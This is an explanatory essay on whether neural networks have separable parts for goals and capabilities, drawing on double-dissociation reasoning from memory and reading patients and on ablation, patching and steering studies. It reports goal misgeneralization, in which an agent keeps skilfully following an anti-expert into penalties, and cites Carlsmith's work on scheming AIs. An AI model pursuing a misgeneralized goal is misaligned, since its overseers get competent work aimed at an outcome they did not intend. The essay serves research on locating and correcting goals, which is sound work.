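# Double Dissociation and the Separability of Goals and Capabilities in Neural Networks

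## What it would mean for goals and capabilities to be separate

Double dissociation is a pattern of evidence from which neuropsychologists infer that two mental functions depend on separate systems in the brain. One patient's injury impairs function A and spares B, while another's impairs B and spares A. The same reasoning can be tried on artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, where researchers can choose the damage themselves. What a network pursues and how well it pursues it are an especially important pair of functions for AI safety. They would show a double dissociation if removing one part of a trained network made it pursue something else equally well, and removing a different part made it pursue the same thing badly. Researchers would then have a place to look for the network's goal, and might be able to replace it without ruining the rest.

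A neural network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives, adds up the products and sends on a result. A training procedure makes small adjustments to the network over a very large number of examples until its outputs score well, so nobody writes out the rules that turn an input into an output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-experts that a language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and refines that list layer by layer until it can give every possible next token a score. The model runs once for each token it writes.

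The multipliers are the network's weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the units produce on one particular input, so they change from prompt to prompt. A goal might be represented in either. An agent that heads for coins in every game it plays presumably does so because of its weights, whereas a model told to book a flight to Lisbon represents that instruction only in its activations.

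### Measuring a goal and a capability

A goal here means the outcome that a system's behaviour tends toward across situations. A capability is how well the system can reach an outcome when it pursues that outcome. This condition matters because a system can fail at things it is able to do when it isn't pursuing them. Harding and Sharadin (2024) include the condition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, where they argue that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try".

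The separation between goals and capabilities is most visible in goal misgeneralization, where a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded in training for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order. An expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, moving skilfully around obstacles while collecting repeated penalties, although its training had never rewarded a wrong order. Agents in mazes and in the platform game CoinRun have failed in a similar way. When the researchers instead flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which Shah and colleagues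 classify as misgeneralization but not goal misgeneralization.

Shah and colleagues define capabilities and goals purely by behaviour. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, by prompting or brief further training, makes it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view that behaviour as doing the task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. This can happen whatever the network's internal structure, and they point out that the model need not have an internal representation of a goal. On these definitions, a goal is just a capability that appears without tuning, so the definitions do not yet distinguish two kinds of thing that could be located in different parts of a network.

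The upside-down agent also shows that an agent's goal is easier to identify when the agent acts competently, even if it does the wrong thing. An agent that flounders may be pursuing its old goal badly or pursuing nothing, and its behaviour provides little evidence of which. This makes "the same thing badly" the harder half of the opening question to establish. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may come from limited capability rather than from the absence of a goal.

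Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a partial way around it. In one of their tasks a language model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, with only a noisy instrument for measuring the blocks. They tested separately how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was the whole job. From those scores they simulated the result the model would get if it made full use of its capabilities, and then computed

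$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{full-use result} - \text{random result}}$$

A model that measures badly but makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if its tower is short. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. The ratio distinguishes a lack of effort from a lack of ability. Damage confined to a capability should lower the scores on the separate tests and leave the ratio near 1. The measure takes the goal as given, though, so a drop in the ratio would show that a model had stopped working toward the tower, but not what it was working toward instead.

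### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that goals and capabilities are separate may mean any of the following:

- Across all possible systems, goals and capabilities can vary independently, so that more or less any level of capability could go with more or less any goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
- One can usefully describe a system's behaviour as if it had both a goal and a set of capabilities.
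- A given trained network contains separable parts, some that fix its goal and others that supply its capabilities.

Experiments that damage a network provide evidence about whether its goals and capabilities depend on different parts of it. The orthogonality thesis does not settle this question, because two equally skilled networks could pursue different goals even if the goal in each depended on nearly every weight.

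Describing goals and capabilities separately can be useful, but it does not show that they are separate inside a network. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capabilities and propensities as separate numbers. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. In the model, more capability never hurts, but a propensity such as risk aversion has to fall within a band, because an agent choosing among gambles does poorly if it is too reckless or too timid. Using both numbers predicted success on tasks better than using either alone. But a propensity is a looser notion than a goal, and two numbers that improve a forecast need not correspond to two places in a network, just as a car's top speed and fuel consumption both depend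 on its engine.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is anything further to find. In their view, attributing a goal to a system expresses how well a formal model fits that system, and the goal need not be fully encoded inside it. For example, a mouse can be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large agents, because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal, and information that a classifier cannot find in the weights might still be easy to find in the activations.

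*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a goal as a mental state that steers behaviour and combines with other goals, as "run the Boston marathon" combines with "avoid injury". Arghal and colleagues looked for such states in a language model navigating grid mazes written as text. Using probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, they recovered the rough positions of the agent and the goal square, along with some of the agent's upcoming moves. This shows that the information is present in the activations. Probing cannot establish whether that information causes the agent to go to the goal square, or whether it could be removed without impairing the agent's ability to navigate.

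### The goal slot

Much of the discussion of AI risk describes networks with separate parts for goals and capabilities. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "goal slot", which holds what the system is after, and a "goal-pursuing engine", which contains its model of the world, its means-end reasoning and its other skills. If training changes the contents of the slot, the same engine smoothly switches to pursuing the new objective. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness, and considers it very much an open question how far real networks will have it. In messy goal-directedness, the appearance of a goal comes from a tangle of local habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and it is hard to distinguish the goal from the skill.

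Carlsmith sees pressures both for and against separating goals from capabilities. A system that has to handle unfamiliar tasks needs general reasoning that it can apply to any goal, and people clearly have some of that. But a trader with good instincts for the bond market will often beat one who reasons out every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in another market. Limited resources and a limited range of training situations therefore favour habits. Carlsmith illustrates how values and skills can mix with two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages for animal charities, while Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. Bob will probably do the job worse however hard he tries, because horror and pity distract him. The mixing need not be total, since some spies do good work inside governments they despise.

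The picture becomes testable if one defines a network's goal as the smallest set of parameters that can be changed to make the network pursue something else without losing capability. A building firm needs only a new blueprint to build a different house just as well, whereas a funnel has to be reshaped to make a ball that rolls down it come to rest somewhere else. A table of memorised responses is like the funnel, because most of its entries would have to change, and a tangle of habits would fall somewhere in between. The share of parameters that need changing would then indicate how close a network comes to having a slot for its goal.

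This definition covers only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be to impair the network's capabilities without changing its goal, like dismissing some of the builders and getting the same house, badly built. The "smallest set of parameters" may also be the wrong measure if the natural unit inside a network is a pattern across many parameters.

The worry that powerful AI will be hard to aim does not depend on the AI having a separate component for its goal. On one version of that worry, the first very capable systems will be messy and have no such component, and much of the difficulty is in giving them anything like a stable one. So failing to find one would not be a reason to worry less.

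### Ways of intervening on a network

Ablation, the nearest counterpart to a brain lesion, is the deliberate removal or replacement of units, weights or directions in a trained model. Researchers often overwrite some activations while the model runs, either with zeros or with their average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard the average as slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. They also describe backup components, which contribute little until another component fails and then make up for much of the loss (about 70 per cent in one case they cite). An ablation can therefore make an important part look dispensable. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image-recognition network, reports that the choice of replacement value and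 score also matters. A basic safeguard is matched random ablation, which removes the same number of comparable parts, chosen at random. If that does the same damage, the part under study is no more important than the others.

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. Given "The Colosseum is in", a language model continues with "Rome". In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the saved values written over one chosen site. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that site carries information about the landmark. Zeroing the site might also have disturbed how the model handles English or statements about places, which the patch holds fixed. Patching one component at a time can miss components that matter. If either of two components is enough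 by itself, corrupting one changes nothing, and if both are necessary, restoring one changes nothing. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that in 171 of 185 runs on three language models, a predicted interaction between two sites was over ten times more visible when both were patched together. Testing components one at a time might well miss a goal that depended on several of them working together.

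Steering means adding or removing a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. In one common method, the researcher records activations on pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite, and averages the differences into a vector $v$. During later runs, the model's activations $x$ become $x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign. This comes close to redirecting a model without changing its abilities, and Raj (2026) measured how close in *How Far Can You Steer?*. For seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four mid-sized models, Raj chose the strongest steering that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within a fixed limit. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 72.7 per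 cent did, though some settings that passed still harmed abilities the benchmarks did not cover. Steering one behaviour can also change others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) charted 67 behaviours in three models and found that such side effects were common and often asymmetric, so that steering one behaviour may change a second while steering the second does not affect the first.

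A subspace is a set of directions in a network's activations or weights. If a network had only three neurons, its state at any moment would be a point in a room, with two neurons' values measured along the edges of the floor and the third's as the height. A direction along an edge involves one neuron, while a slanted direction can involve all three. A flat sheet through the room, at any tilt, is a two-dimensional subspace. Slanted directions matter because networks can represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own nearly perpendicular direction. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single neuron may then respond to several unrelated concepts. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) concludes that unspecialised neurons do not prove that a network lacks modules,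 meaning parts that serve one function and that one can damage without damaging the others. Two functions can occupy separate subspaces even if every neuron takes part in both. However, patching a subspace can change behaviour by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

An experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) applied this idea directly to goals, using networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The researchers picked the 20 activation dimensions, out of 1,024, that best distinguished one task from another, and copied their values from a run on task A into a run on task B. The movements for task B continued undisturbed. The paper presents this as evidence that goal identity is separable from motor execution, but acknowledges that it does not show control over which goal the robot selects. If the robot neither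 stumbled nor switched to task A, the swap impaired nothing, and copying 20 dimensions that the rest of the network ignores would have had the same result. The experiment would then not show even a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one function and spares another.

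## Two memory patients and the inference to separate systems

The best-known double dissociation in memory research comes from two patients, HM and KF. HM could hold a few digits in mind but could not form lasting memories of new events. KF could barely repeat two digits but learned new material at a normal rate. Together, the two cases were strong evidence against the leading model of memory in the 1960s.

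### HM and KF

HM was a motor winder who had had epileptic seizures since he was ten, and by his late twenties they had left him unable to work. In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, up to eight centimetres back from the tips and including part of the hippocampus. The seizures became less disabling, but HM could no longer retain new experiences. When he took psychological tests 19 months after the operation, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He had been talking to a doctor just before he came into the room, but he denied that anyone had spoken to him.

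Scoville and Milner (1957) reported the results in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*. HM's IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but he scored only 67 on a standard memory scale. In one part of that scale, people have to learn pairs of words. HM got none of the difficult pairs right, did poorly on the easy ones and did not improve with practice. Once he had turned to a new task, he could not recall the previous one, or even recognise it when the examiner repeated it. His early memories seemed normal.

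HM's short-term memory, which holds information for a few seconds, had survived. In *Double Dissociation*, the philosopher Martin Davies (2010) gives HM's digit span as six, meaning that HM could repeat six digits in order straight after hearing them. He did badly at repeating stories immediately, but a story is presumably too long to hold in short-term memory.

Scoville and Milner examined ten patients, and the others help connect the memory loss with the hippocampus. The impairment was generally worse where the surgeon had removed more of the hippocampus, though one patient with a smaller removal was as badly affected as HM. In another patient, the removal stopped after four centimetres and spared the hippocampus. Her memory score was 125, in line with her IQ of 122.

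KF had fractured his skull in a motorcycle accident at about 17, injuring the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. In *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, Warrington and Shallice (1969) read him digits at one per second and asked him to repeat them. He correctly repeated all 20 single digits, 12 of 20 pairs, 6 of 20 strings of three and 1 of 20 strings of four.

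Poor hearing or poor speech might have explained this, so Warrington and Shallice tested both. KF listened to lists of 20 digits and tapped whenever he heard a particular one. He caught all 20 targets with one false alarm, so he perceived the digits well enough. He did no better when he pointed to the digits on a card instead of saying them, so the problem was not in speaking either. When he saw the digits instead of hearing them, he did better, repeating 19 of 20 pairs correctly, which suggests that the injury had mainly affected memory for speech.

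KF's long-term memory seemed normal. He scored 14.5 on the same kind of word-pair test that HM had failed, against an average of 15.7 for his age group. He learned a list of ten words in seven attempts, compared with an average of nine for healthy people, and still remembered seven of the words two months later.

| | Digits repeated in order | Learning pairs of words |
|---|---|---|
| HM | Six | No difficult pairs, few easy ones |
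| KF | Two at best | Close to average |

### The model that KF contradicted

Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, describes the model that dominated at the time, which Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin gave its best-known form in 1968. In this model, information passed from the senses into a short-term store, and from there into long-term memory. People also used the short-term store as a workspace to rehearse material and choose how to respond.

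HM fitted this model well, because his short-term store was working and the operation had damaged something further along. KF did not fit, because if everything had to pass through the short-term store, a patient whose store held one or two items should have learned very slowly. According to Davies, when Elizabeth Warrington first suggested to Tim Shallice that KF had this combination of deficits, Shallice told her it was theoretically impossible. The model also implied that people like KF would have trouble with most kinds of thinking, since they had lost most of their workspace, yet Baddeley notes that such patients had few difficulties in everyday life.

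KF's scores alone contradict the model, because they are a single dissociation in the direction the model ruled out. Concluding that short-term and long-term memory depend on separate systems also requires the evidence from HM, who repeated digits easily but could not learn word pairs. Without it, KF's scores could be explained by supposing that repeating digits is simply harder than learning word pairs, and that any injury to a single memory system would affect it first.

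Psychologists moved towards models in which information could reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for speech. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch had no access to patients like KF, so they tried to mimic the impairment in students by having them repeat strings of up to eight digits while solving reasoning problems. With the longest strings the students took about 50 per cent longer, but their error rate stayed at about 5 per cent. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the workspace had several parts, with a store for speech, another for visual material and a system that directs attention.

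### Teuber's argument

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, 14 years before Warrington and Shallice published their study of KF. As Davies reconstructs his argument, Teuber began with the finding that damage to both temporal lobes makes it hard to tell objects apart by sight. He wanted to know whether the temporal lobes served vision in particular. An obvious check was to see whether the same damage left another sense, such as touch, intact. If it did, the temporal lobes would seem to have a specifically visual function.

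Teuber thought this check was too weak, partly because of experiments by Karl Lashley, who had trained rats to run mazes and then destroyed parts of their cortex. Lashley (1930) reported in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* that destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's memory of a complex maze, and that it hardly mattered which part he destroyed. Rats that had learned a simpler maze could lose as much as half of the cortex without any effect. Similarly, Lashley's colleague Carlyle Jacobsen found that monkeys with damage to the frontal or parietal lobes could still open simple puzzle boxes, but not a box that combined the same latches.

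Lashley concluded that one area of the brain can work at different levels of complexity, and that a lesion may disturb its more complex functions while leaving the simpler ones intact. So the rats' results don't show that one part of the cortex handles complex mazes and another handles simple ones. Similarly, if a patient can distinguish objects by touch but not by sight, vision may just be more vulnerable to damage than touch.

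Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with a lesion somewhere else and the opposite impairment. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Patient A fails the visual task, which suggests that this task depends on an area that includes the site of A's lesion.
2. Patient B passes the visual task, which suggests that this area does not extend as far as the site of B's lesion.
3. Patient B fails the touch task, so touch is not simply too robust for brain damage to disturb. A's success on that task suggests instead that A's lesion lies outside the area that touch depends on.
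4. The same reasoning with the two tasks exchanged suggests that touch depends on an area that includes B's lesion, and that vision does not need that area.

Teuber called this pattern "what is needed for conclusive proof". But the third step assumes that the two injuries are comparable. If B's injury is much more severe than A's, B might fail at touch because severe damage disturbs even a robust function. A's success would then show only that milder damage leaves that function intact.

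### What the inference assumes

Cognitive neuropsychology, which emerged as a research programme in the 1960s, studies people with brain injuries to learn how the mind is organised. Researchers in the field usually drop Teuber's requirement that the two lesions be in different places. HM and KF count as a double dissociation because of their test scores, and would even if nobody knew where their injuries were. Davies describes three assumptions that let researchers draw conclusions about the normal mind from such scores.

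**The mind has components.** They need only be somewhat independent of one another, like the parts of a stereo system. Davies calls such components modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word more strictly, for components that share a cluster of further properties.

A brain injury can impair or destroy a component, or a connection between components, but does not create new ones. Patients may still work around their difficulties by using the surviving components differently. KF, for instance, might learn a list by concentrating on what the words mean instead of how they sound.

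**Normal people share one architecture.** They all have the same components, connected in the same way, although some people's components work better than others'. This lets psychologists combine results from two different men. If KF's memory had been organised unusually before his accident, psychologists could learn little from his scores about how HM's memory had worked.

The third assumption concerns people before their injuries. After injury, two patients with the same diagnosis may have quite different damage, and Alfonso Caramazza argued that averaging their scores could produce an average that matches no actual patient. This is why so much of the evidence comes from detailed studies of single patients.

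Some of these assumptions are easier to satisfy in an artificial network. Researchers can make different lesions in two copies of the same trained network, so they don't have to assume that two individuals started out alike. They also choose where to make the lesions, which brings their experiments closer to Teuber's original definition. A network cannot grow new parts if nobody trains it after the damage, although backup components may take over. But researchers cannot assume that the network has separate components for goals and capabilities, because that is what the experiment is meant to test.

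### How one system can look like two

Teuber's third step can fail when a single system performs two tasks and damage reduces a resource that both need. The loss may affect the two tasks differently, and Shallice calls a dissociation that arises in this way a resource artefact.

For example, suppose that the score on task II is 100 minus the percentage of the system that an injury has destroyed. The score on task I stays high after moderate damage but collapses after severe damage. Patient A has lost 30 per cent of the system and scores 95 on task I, while patient B has lost 80 per cent and scores 10.

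| | Damage | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 30% | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B | 80% | 10 | 20 |

Patient A does better on task I than on task II, and the reverse is true of patient B. But A outscores B on both tasks, as one would expect if B had more damage to the same system. Someone who compared only each patient's own two scores might mistake this pattern for a double dissociation and infer that there were two systems.

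This explanation is no longer available if each patient outscores the other on one task, which makes the pattern a crossover double dissociation. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the amounts of damage, and let $f_1(d)$ and $f_2(d)$ be the scores on the two tasks after damage $d$. Assume that more damage never improves either score. If A outscores B on task I, A must have less damage:

$$f_1(d_A) > f_1(d_B) \;\Rightarrow\; d_A < d_B$$

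If B outscores A on task II, then B must have less damage:

$$f_2(d_B) > f_2(d_A) \;\Rightarrow\; d_B < d_A$$

Both cannot be true, so no single amount of damage to one shared resource can produce the crossover. The result holds whatever the shapes of the two curves, as long as neither ever rises with damage. (Reversed association, a later criterion, is meant to rule out a single process even when more of the resource might make one task worse.)

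The inference to separate systems requires the two patients to differ reliably on both tasks. Davies points out that this condition can fail even when each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other. Suppose that the normal range on both tasks begins at 80. A scores 95 on task I and 79 on task II, while B scores 30 and 81. Each patient is then normal on one task and impaired on the other, with a large difference between the two scores. But the patients differ by only two points on task II, which could easily be chance. A single system would explain all four scores if mild damage to it lowered scores on task II to about 80 and further damage lowered them no more.

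HM and KF seem to meet this requirement. HM could repeat six digits, while KF often failed with two. KF recalled all ten word pairs, including the difficult ones, when given a fourth attempt, whereas HM never recalled a difficult pair. One memory system with a single resource, more depleted in one man than the other, could not produce those scores.

### Crossovers without a separate system for each task

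Ruling out one explanation does not establish that each task has its own system. Shallice himself gave a counterexample using blind spots. Suppose one patient sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but is blind at 15 degrees, and another patient has the reverse problem. Each patient would outperform the other at one of the two positions, but the brain does not have a separate system for each position. Similar cells cover the whole visual field, and the two injuries have affected different regions of one continuous map.

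The proof does not apply here because the damage has a location as well as a size, so it isn't a single quantity, and each task depends on a particular location. Any network that spreads similar inputs across neighbouring units could behave in the same way. Removing one group of units might spoil an agent's performance in the left half of a maze, and removing another might spoil it in the right half, even though the agent uses the same method in both.

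Another possibility is that the system does have separate components, but none of them belongs to just one task. Suppose that both tasks use components M1 and M2, with task I depending mostly on M1 and task II mostly on M2. If $a$ and $b$ are the percentages of damage to M1 and M2, the scores might be

$$\text{task I} = 100 - 0.8a - 0.2b$$

$$\text{task II} = 100 - 0.2a - 0.8b$$

A patient who loses half of M1 scores 60 on task I and 90 on task II, while a patient who loses half of M2 scores 90 on task I and 60 on task II. Together they show a crossover double dissociation, even though both tasks use both components. Davies calls such cases complementary resource artefacts, because each component produces its own artefact and the two point in opposite directions.

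More extensive damage can sometimes reveal that two tasks share a component. Destroying M1 completely would leave task I at 20 and lower task II to 80, whereas losing a component that served only task I would not affect task II. Partial damage is less informative, particularly if a task tolerates small losses and declines only after large ones. An agent's choice of destination and its skill at getting there might be related in this way if both relied on the same internal map but one needed the map to be much more detailed.

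A defender of the old memory model could also appeal to unequal reliance, though this explanation is less plausible than a second route. Perhaps all new memories do pass through the short-term store, but learning word pairs needs so little of it that KF's one or two remaining places were enough. HM would then have lost a later component that only long-term memory uses. This account is consistent with the crossover, but because KF learned at a normal rate with most of the store gone, it has to give the store a very small part in learning. It also doesn't explain why losing a general workspace had so little effect on the rest of KF's thinking.

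### An inference to the best explanation

These counterexamples show that a double dissociation does not logically entail separate systems, but neuropsychologists had not claimed that it does, though critics have often written as if they had. Davies cites papers with titles such as "Why double dissociations don't mean much", and remarks that nobody has published one called "Reaction times don't mean much". Everyone in psychology accepts that reaction times cannot prove a theory but uses them as evidence anyway, and Davies thinks double dissociations should be treated the same way.

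Davies argues that reasoning from a double dissociation to separate systems was always an inference to the best explanation. Researchers compare the theories that could account for the evidence and favour the one that explains the most and is most probable given everything else they know. A detective reasons this way from footprints to a burglar, knowing that someone else could have worn the burglar's shoes. To refute the inference, a critic therefore has to show that another explanation is at least as good, not just that it is possible.

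The history mostly supports Davies's claim that the field never depended on treating double dissociation as logical proof of separate systems. In 1968 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out the "logical insufficiency" of double dissociation, and in 1989 he called the inference "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that". But at least some researchers did make the mistake. Teuber wrote of conclusive proof, and Shallice, who worked out the problem of resource artefacts, complained in 1988 that people had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate systems as though they almost had the force of logic.

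The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a more general difficulty in 1994. Since several architectures can produce the same pattern of impairments, data from patients may never be enough to identify the right one. Davies replies that no experimental science has a method guaranteed to find the correct theory from one kind of data, and that it is enough if data from patients can shift the balance of support between competing theories.

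This reply is persuasive, but it means that the strength of a double dissociation as evidence depends on which theories are being compared. HM's and KF's scores were powerful evidence in 1969 because the leading model ruled out a patient like KF. The same scores would be weaker evidence for choosing between two theories that both allowed for him. Simulations with small neural networks have since added to the explanations researchers need to consider. Similarly, a double dissociation between an agent's goal and its capabilities in an ablation experiment would be strong evidence against a single shared resource, but weaker evidence against two shared components on which the goal and the capabilities relied unequally.

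### Was the division between short and long?

Even when two tasks clearly depend on different things, those things can be hard to identify. Repeating digits and learning word pairs differ in how long a person has to remember the material, how meaningful it is, whether its order matters and how many times the person hears it. Any of these differences might explain why HM and KF had opposite difficulties.

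Ranganath and Blumenfeld (2005), in *Doubts about double dissociations between short- and long-term memory*, argue that the length of the delay may not be what matters. Patients with poor digit spans can learn familiar words normally, but they are severely impaired at learning meaningless spoken words, even over long periods. Baddeley describes an Italian patient, PV, who learned to associate pairs of Italian words as quickly as healthy people did. But she had not learned any of eight Russian words by the time everyone in the comparison group had learned all of them. Her difficulty seems to have been with unfamiliar sounds, whether she had to remember them for seconds or for much longer.

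Amnesic patients may also have more trouble over short periods than their digit spans suggest. Ranganath and Blumenfeld reviewed five studies in which such patients, including some with extensive damage to the inner temporal lobes, had to remember unfamiliar visual objects. Four of the studies found impairments after delays of ten seconds or less. The damage in some patients may have spread to nearby visual areas, but monkeys with more precise lesions had similar impairments. Digits are so familiar that other parts of the brain can probably hold them without help, which would explain why HM's digit span was normal.

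On this view, the two kinds of injury affect different kinds of material, such as speech sounds and unfamiliar objects, and each can impair memory over both short and long delays. Baddeley, however, thinks there is a short-term store for speech and that one of its main purposes is to help people learn new words. Damage to that store would then explain PV's failure with Russian, so the failure would be no reason to doubt that the store exists.

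In *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different*, Norris (2017) argues that the two stores are separate because short-term memory must hold things a person has never encountered before, several copies of the same item, and temporary links between items. For example, someone who remembers a telephone number with three sevens in it has to keep track of all three and their positions. Norris argues that merely reactivating the long-term memory of "seven" would not be enough.

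Norris's argument supports a distinction between the stores but does not settle what the patients' injuries damaged. KF's normal learning of familiar words is still good evidence that this learning does not require an intact short-term store for speech. Testing the broader claim, that HM had lost memory over long periods and KF over short ones, would require varying the delay while keeping the material the same.

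## A reading network that loses concrete or abstract words

After brain damage, two patients known as CAV and PW had trouble reading different kinds of words. CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words aloud correctly but only 36 per cent of concrete ones. He could read "applause", "evidence" and "inferior", but not "milk" or "tree". PW read 67 per cent of concrete words and only 13 per cent of abstract ones. Each patient outscored the other on one kind of word, so their scores form a crossover double dissociation, although they come from separate studies and the word lists may not have been equally hard. A neural network reproduced both patterns, which gave researchers a reason to doubt the obvious inference that the brain has one system for reading concrete words and another for abstract words.

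PW's difficulty is typical of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which patients misread words as others with related meanings, such as "river" as "ocean". Nearly all of these patients read concrete words better than abstract ones. KF, the patient with the very short digit span, also had the disorder, and read 73 per cent of concrete words and 14 per cent of abstract ones. By the early 1990s researchers had described more than 30 people with deep dyslexia, but CAV was the only known patient who read abstract words better than concrete ones, so half of the double dissociation depends on a single case.

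### How the network reads a word

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, built a network that pronounces written words through their meanings. It has 32 units for letters, which send activity through 10 intermediate units to 98 units for meaning. Each meaning unit stands for one feature, such as "living", "found in woods" or "has duration", and a word's meaning is the set of features the word switches on. A second network then turns this set into speech sounds.

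The first pass from letters to meaning gives only a rough pattern, with some features wrong or half active. Ten more units, called clean-up units, receive activity from the meaning units and send activity back to them. Over several cycles, this pulls the rough pattern toward the nearest meaning the network has learned, much as a spelling checker replaces a misspelt word with the closest one in its dictionary. A learned pattern that draws in similar patterns is called an attractor.

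Plaut and Shallice used 40 words, pairing each concrete word with an abstract one that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact" or "rope" and "role". They gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features and the abstract words 4.7. They based this choice on evidence that people find it easier to state facts about concrete things, and on the idea that an abstract word's meaning depends more on its context. For example, "phase" means slightly different things in "phase of the moon" and "phase of development".

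They trained the network by back-propagation, which adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. They also added random noise to the letters, which led the network to develop strong attractors. After 4,700 passes through the words, every meaning unit settled close to its correct value. They trained the speech network separately and then joined the two. The complete network could read all 40 words.

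### Damage at two sites

Plaut and Shallice next removed a random share of the connections at one site, tested the network, and repeated this 50 times for each site and each amount of damage. The average scores included these:

| Connections removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% from letters to intermediate units | 53% | 25% |
| 25% from meaning to clean-up units | 71% | 71% |
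| 70% from meaning to clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

The first and last rows form a crossover double dissociation like PW and CAV's. The network's gaps are smaller than the patients' (27 points versus PW's 54, and 14 versus CAV's 19) but go in the same directions.

Plaut and Shallice explain the pattern by the number of features each word has. Damage to the direct pathway from letters to meaning makes the rough meaning it produces less accurate. A concrete word still has enough correct features to activate the clean-up units strongly, and they restore the rest. An abstract word starts with only four or five features, so it activates the clean-up units weakly and its errors remain. Moderate damage to the clean-up connections harms both kinds of word about equally. Severe damage removes the help that most concrete words need, but the direct pathway can still produce the right meaning for many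 abstract words by itself.

They looked inside the undamaged network for signs that concrete words relied more on the clean-up units and abstract words more on the direct pathway. Most clean-up units ended up almost fully on or off for concrete words but tended to stay near the midpoint for abstract words, which suggests that the units had less influence on abstract words. However, the patterns for concrete words were better organised by meaning throughout. If abstract words relied more on the direct pathway, their patterns might have been the better organised ones before clean-up began. The evidence that concrete words make more use of the clean-up units is therefore stronger than the evidence that the direct pathway serves abstract words especially well.

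The network's mistakes also resembled those of the patients. After damage to the direct pathway, it tended to misread abstract words as more concrete ones, as people with deep dyslexia do. After severe damage to the clean-up pathway, it tended to misread words as more abstract ones. The patient CAV did this too, and 63 per cent of his visual errors were more abstract than the word he was shown. These similarities make the network a more credible account of the patients than the reading scores alone would.

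The network uses both sites to read every word, first producing an approximation of the word's meaning and then refining it, so neither site is dedicated to one kind of word. Removing 70 per cent of the connections to the clean-up units, for example, also cut the score for abstract words, from 100 to 43 per cent. Two functions can therefore dissociate even when neither lesion site is dedicated to one of them.

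In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan describe how this can happen in general. The items in two categories differ in another characteristic, which determines how heavily each item relies on each part of a single system. In this network, that characteristic is the number of features. A concrete word with only five features would presumably behave like an abstract one, but someone who tested only ordinary concrete and abstract words would not discover this.

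The network is a working example of complementary resource artefacts, in which two tasks share two components but rely on them unequally. Davies thinks providing such examples is the main contribution of these models. When psychologists used box-and-arrow diagrams, one in which every component served both tasks was barely a candidate for explaining a double dissociation, because it did not show how the dissociation would arise. The network made this kind of explanation a serious competitor. That does not make it the correct explanation of CAV and PW, particularly since the result depends on feature counts that Plaut and Shallice chose.

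### Equally large lesions with opposite effects

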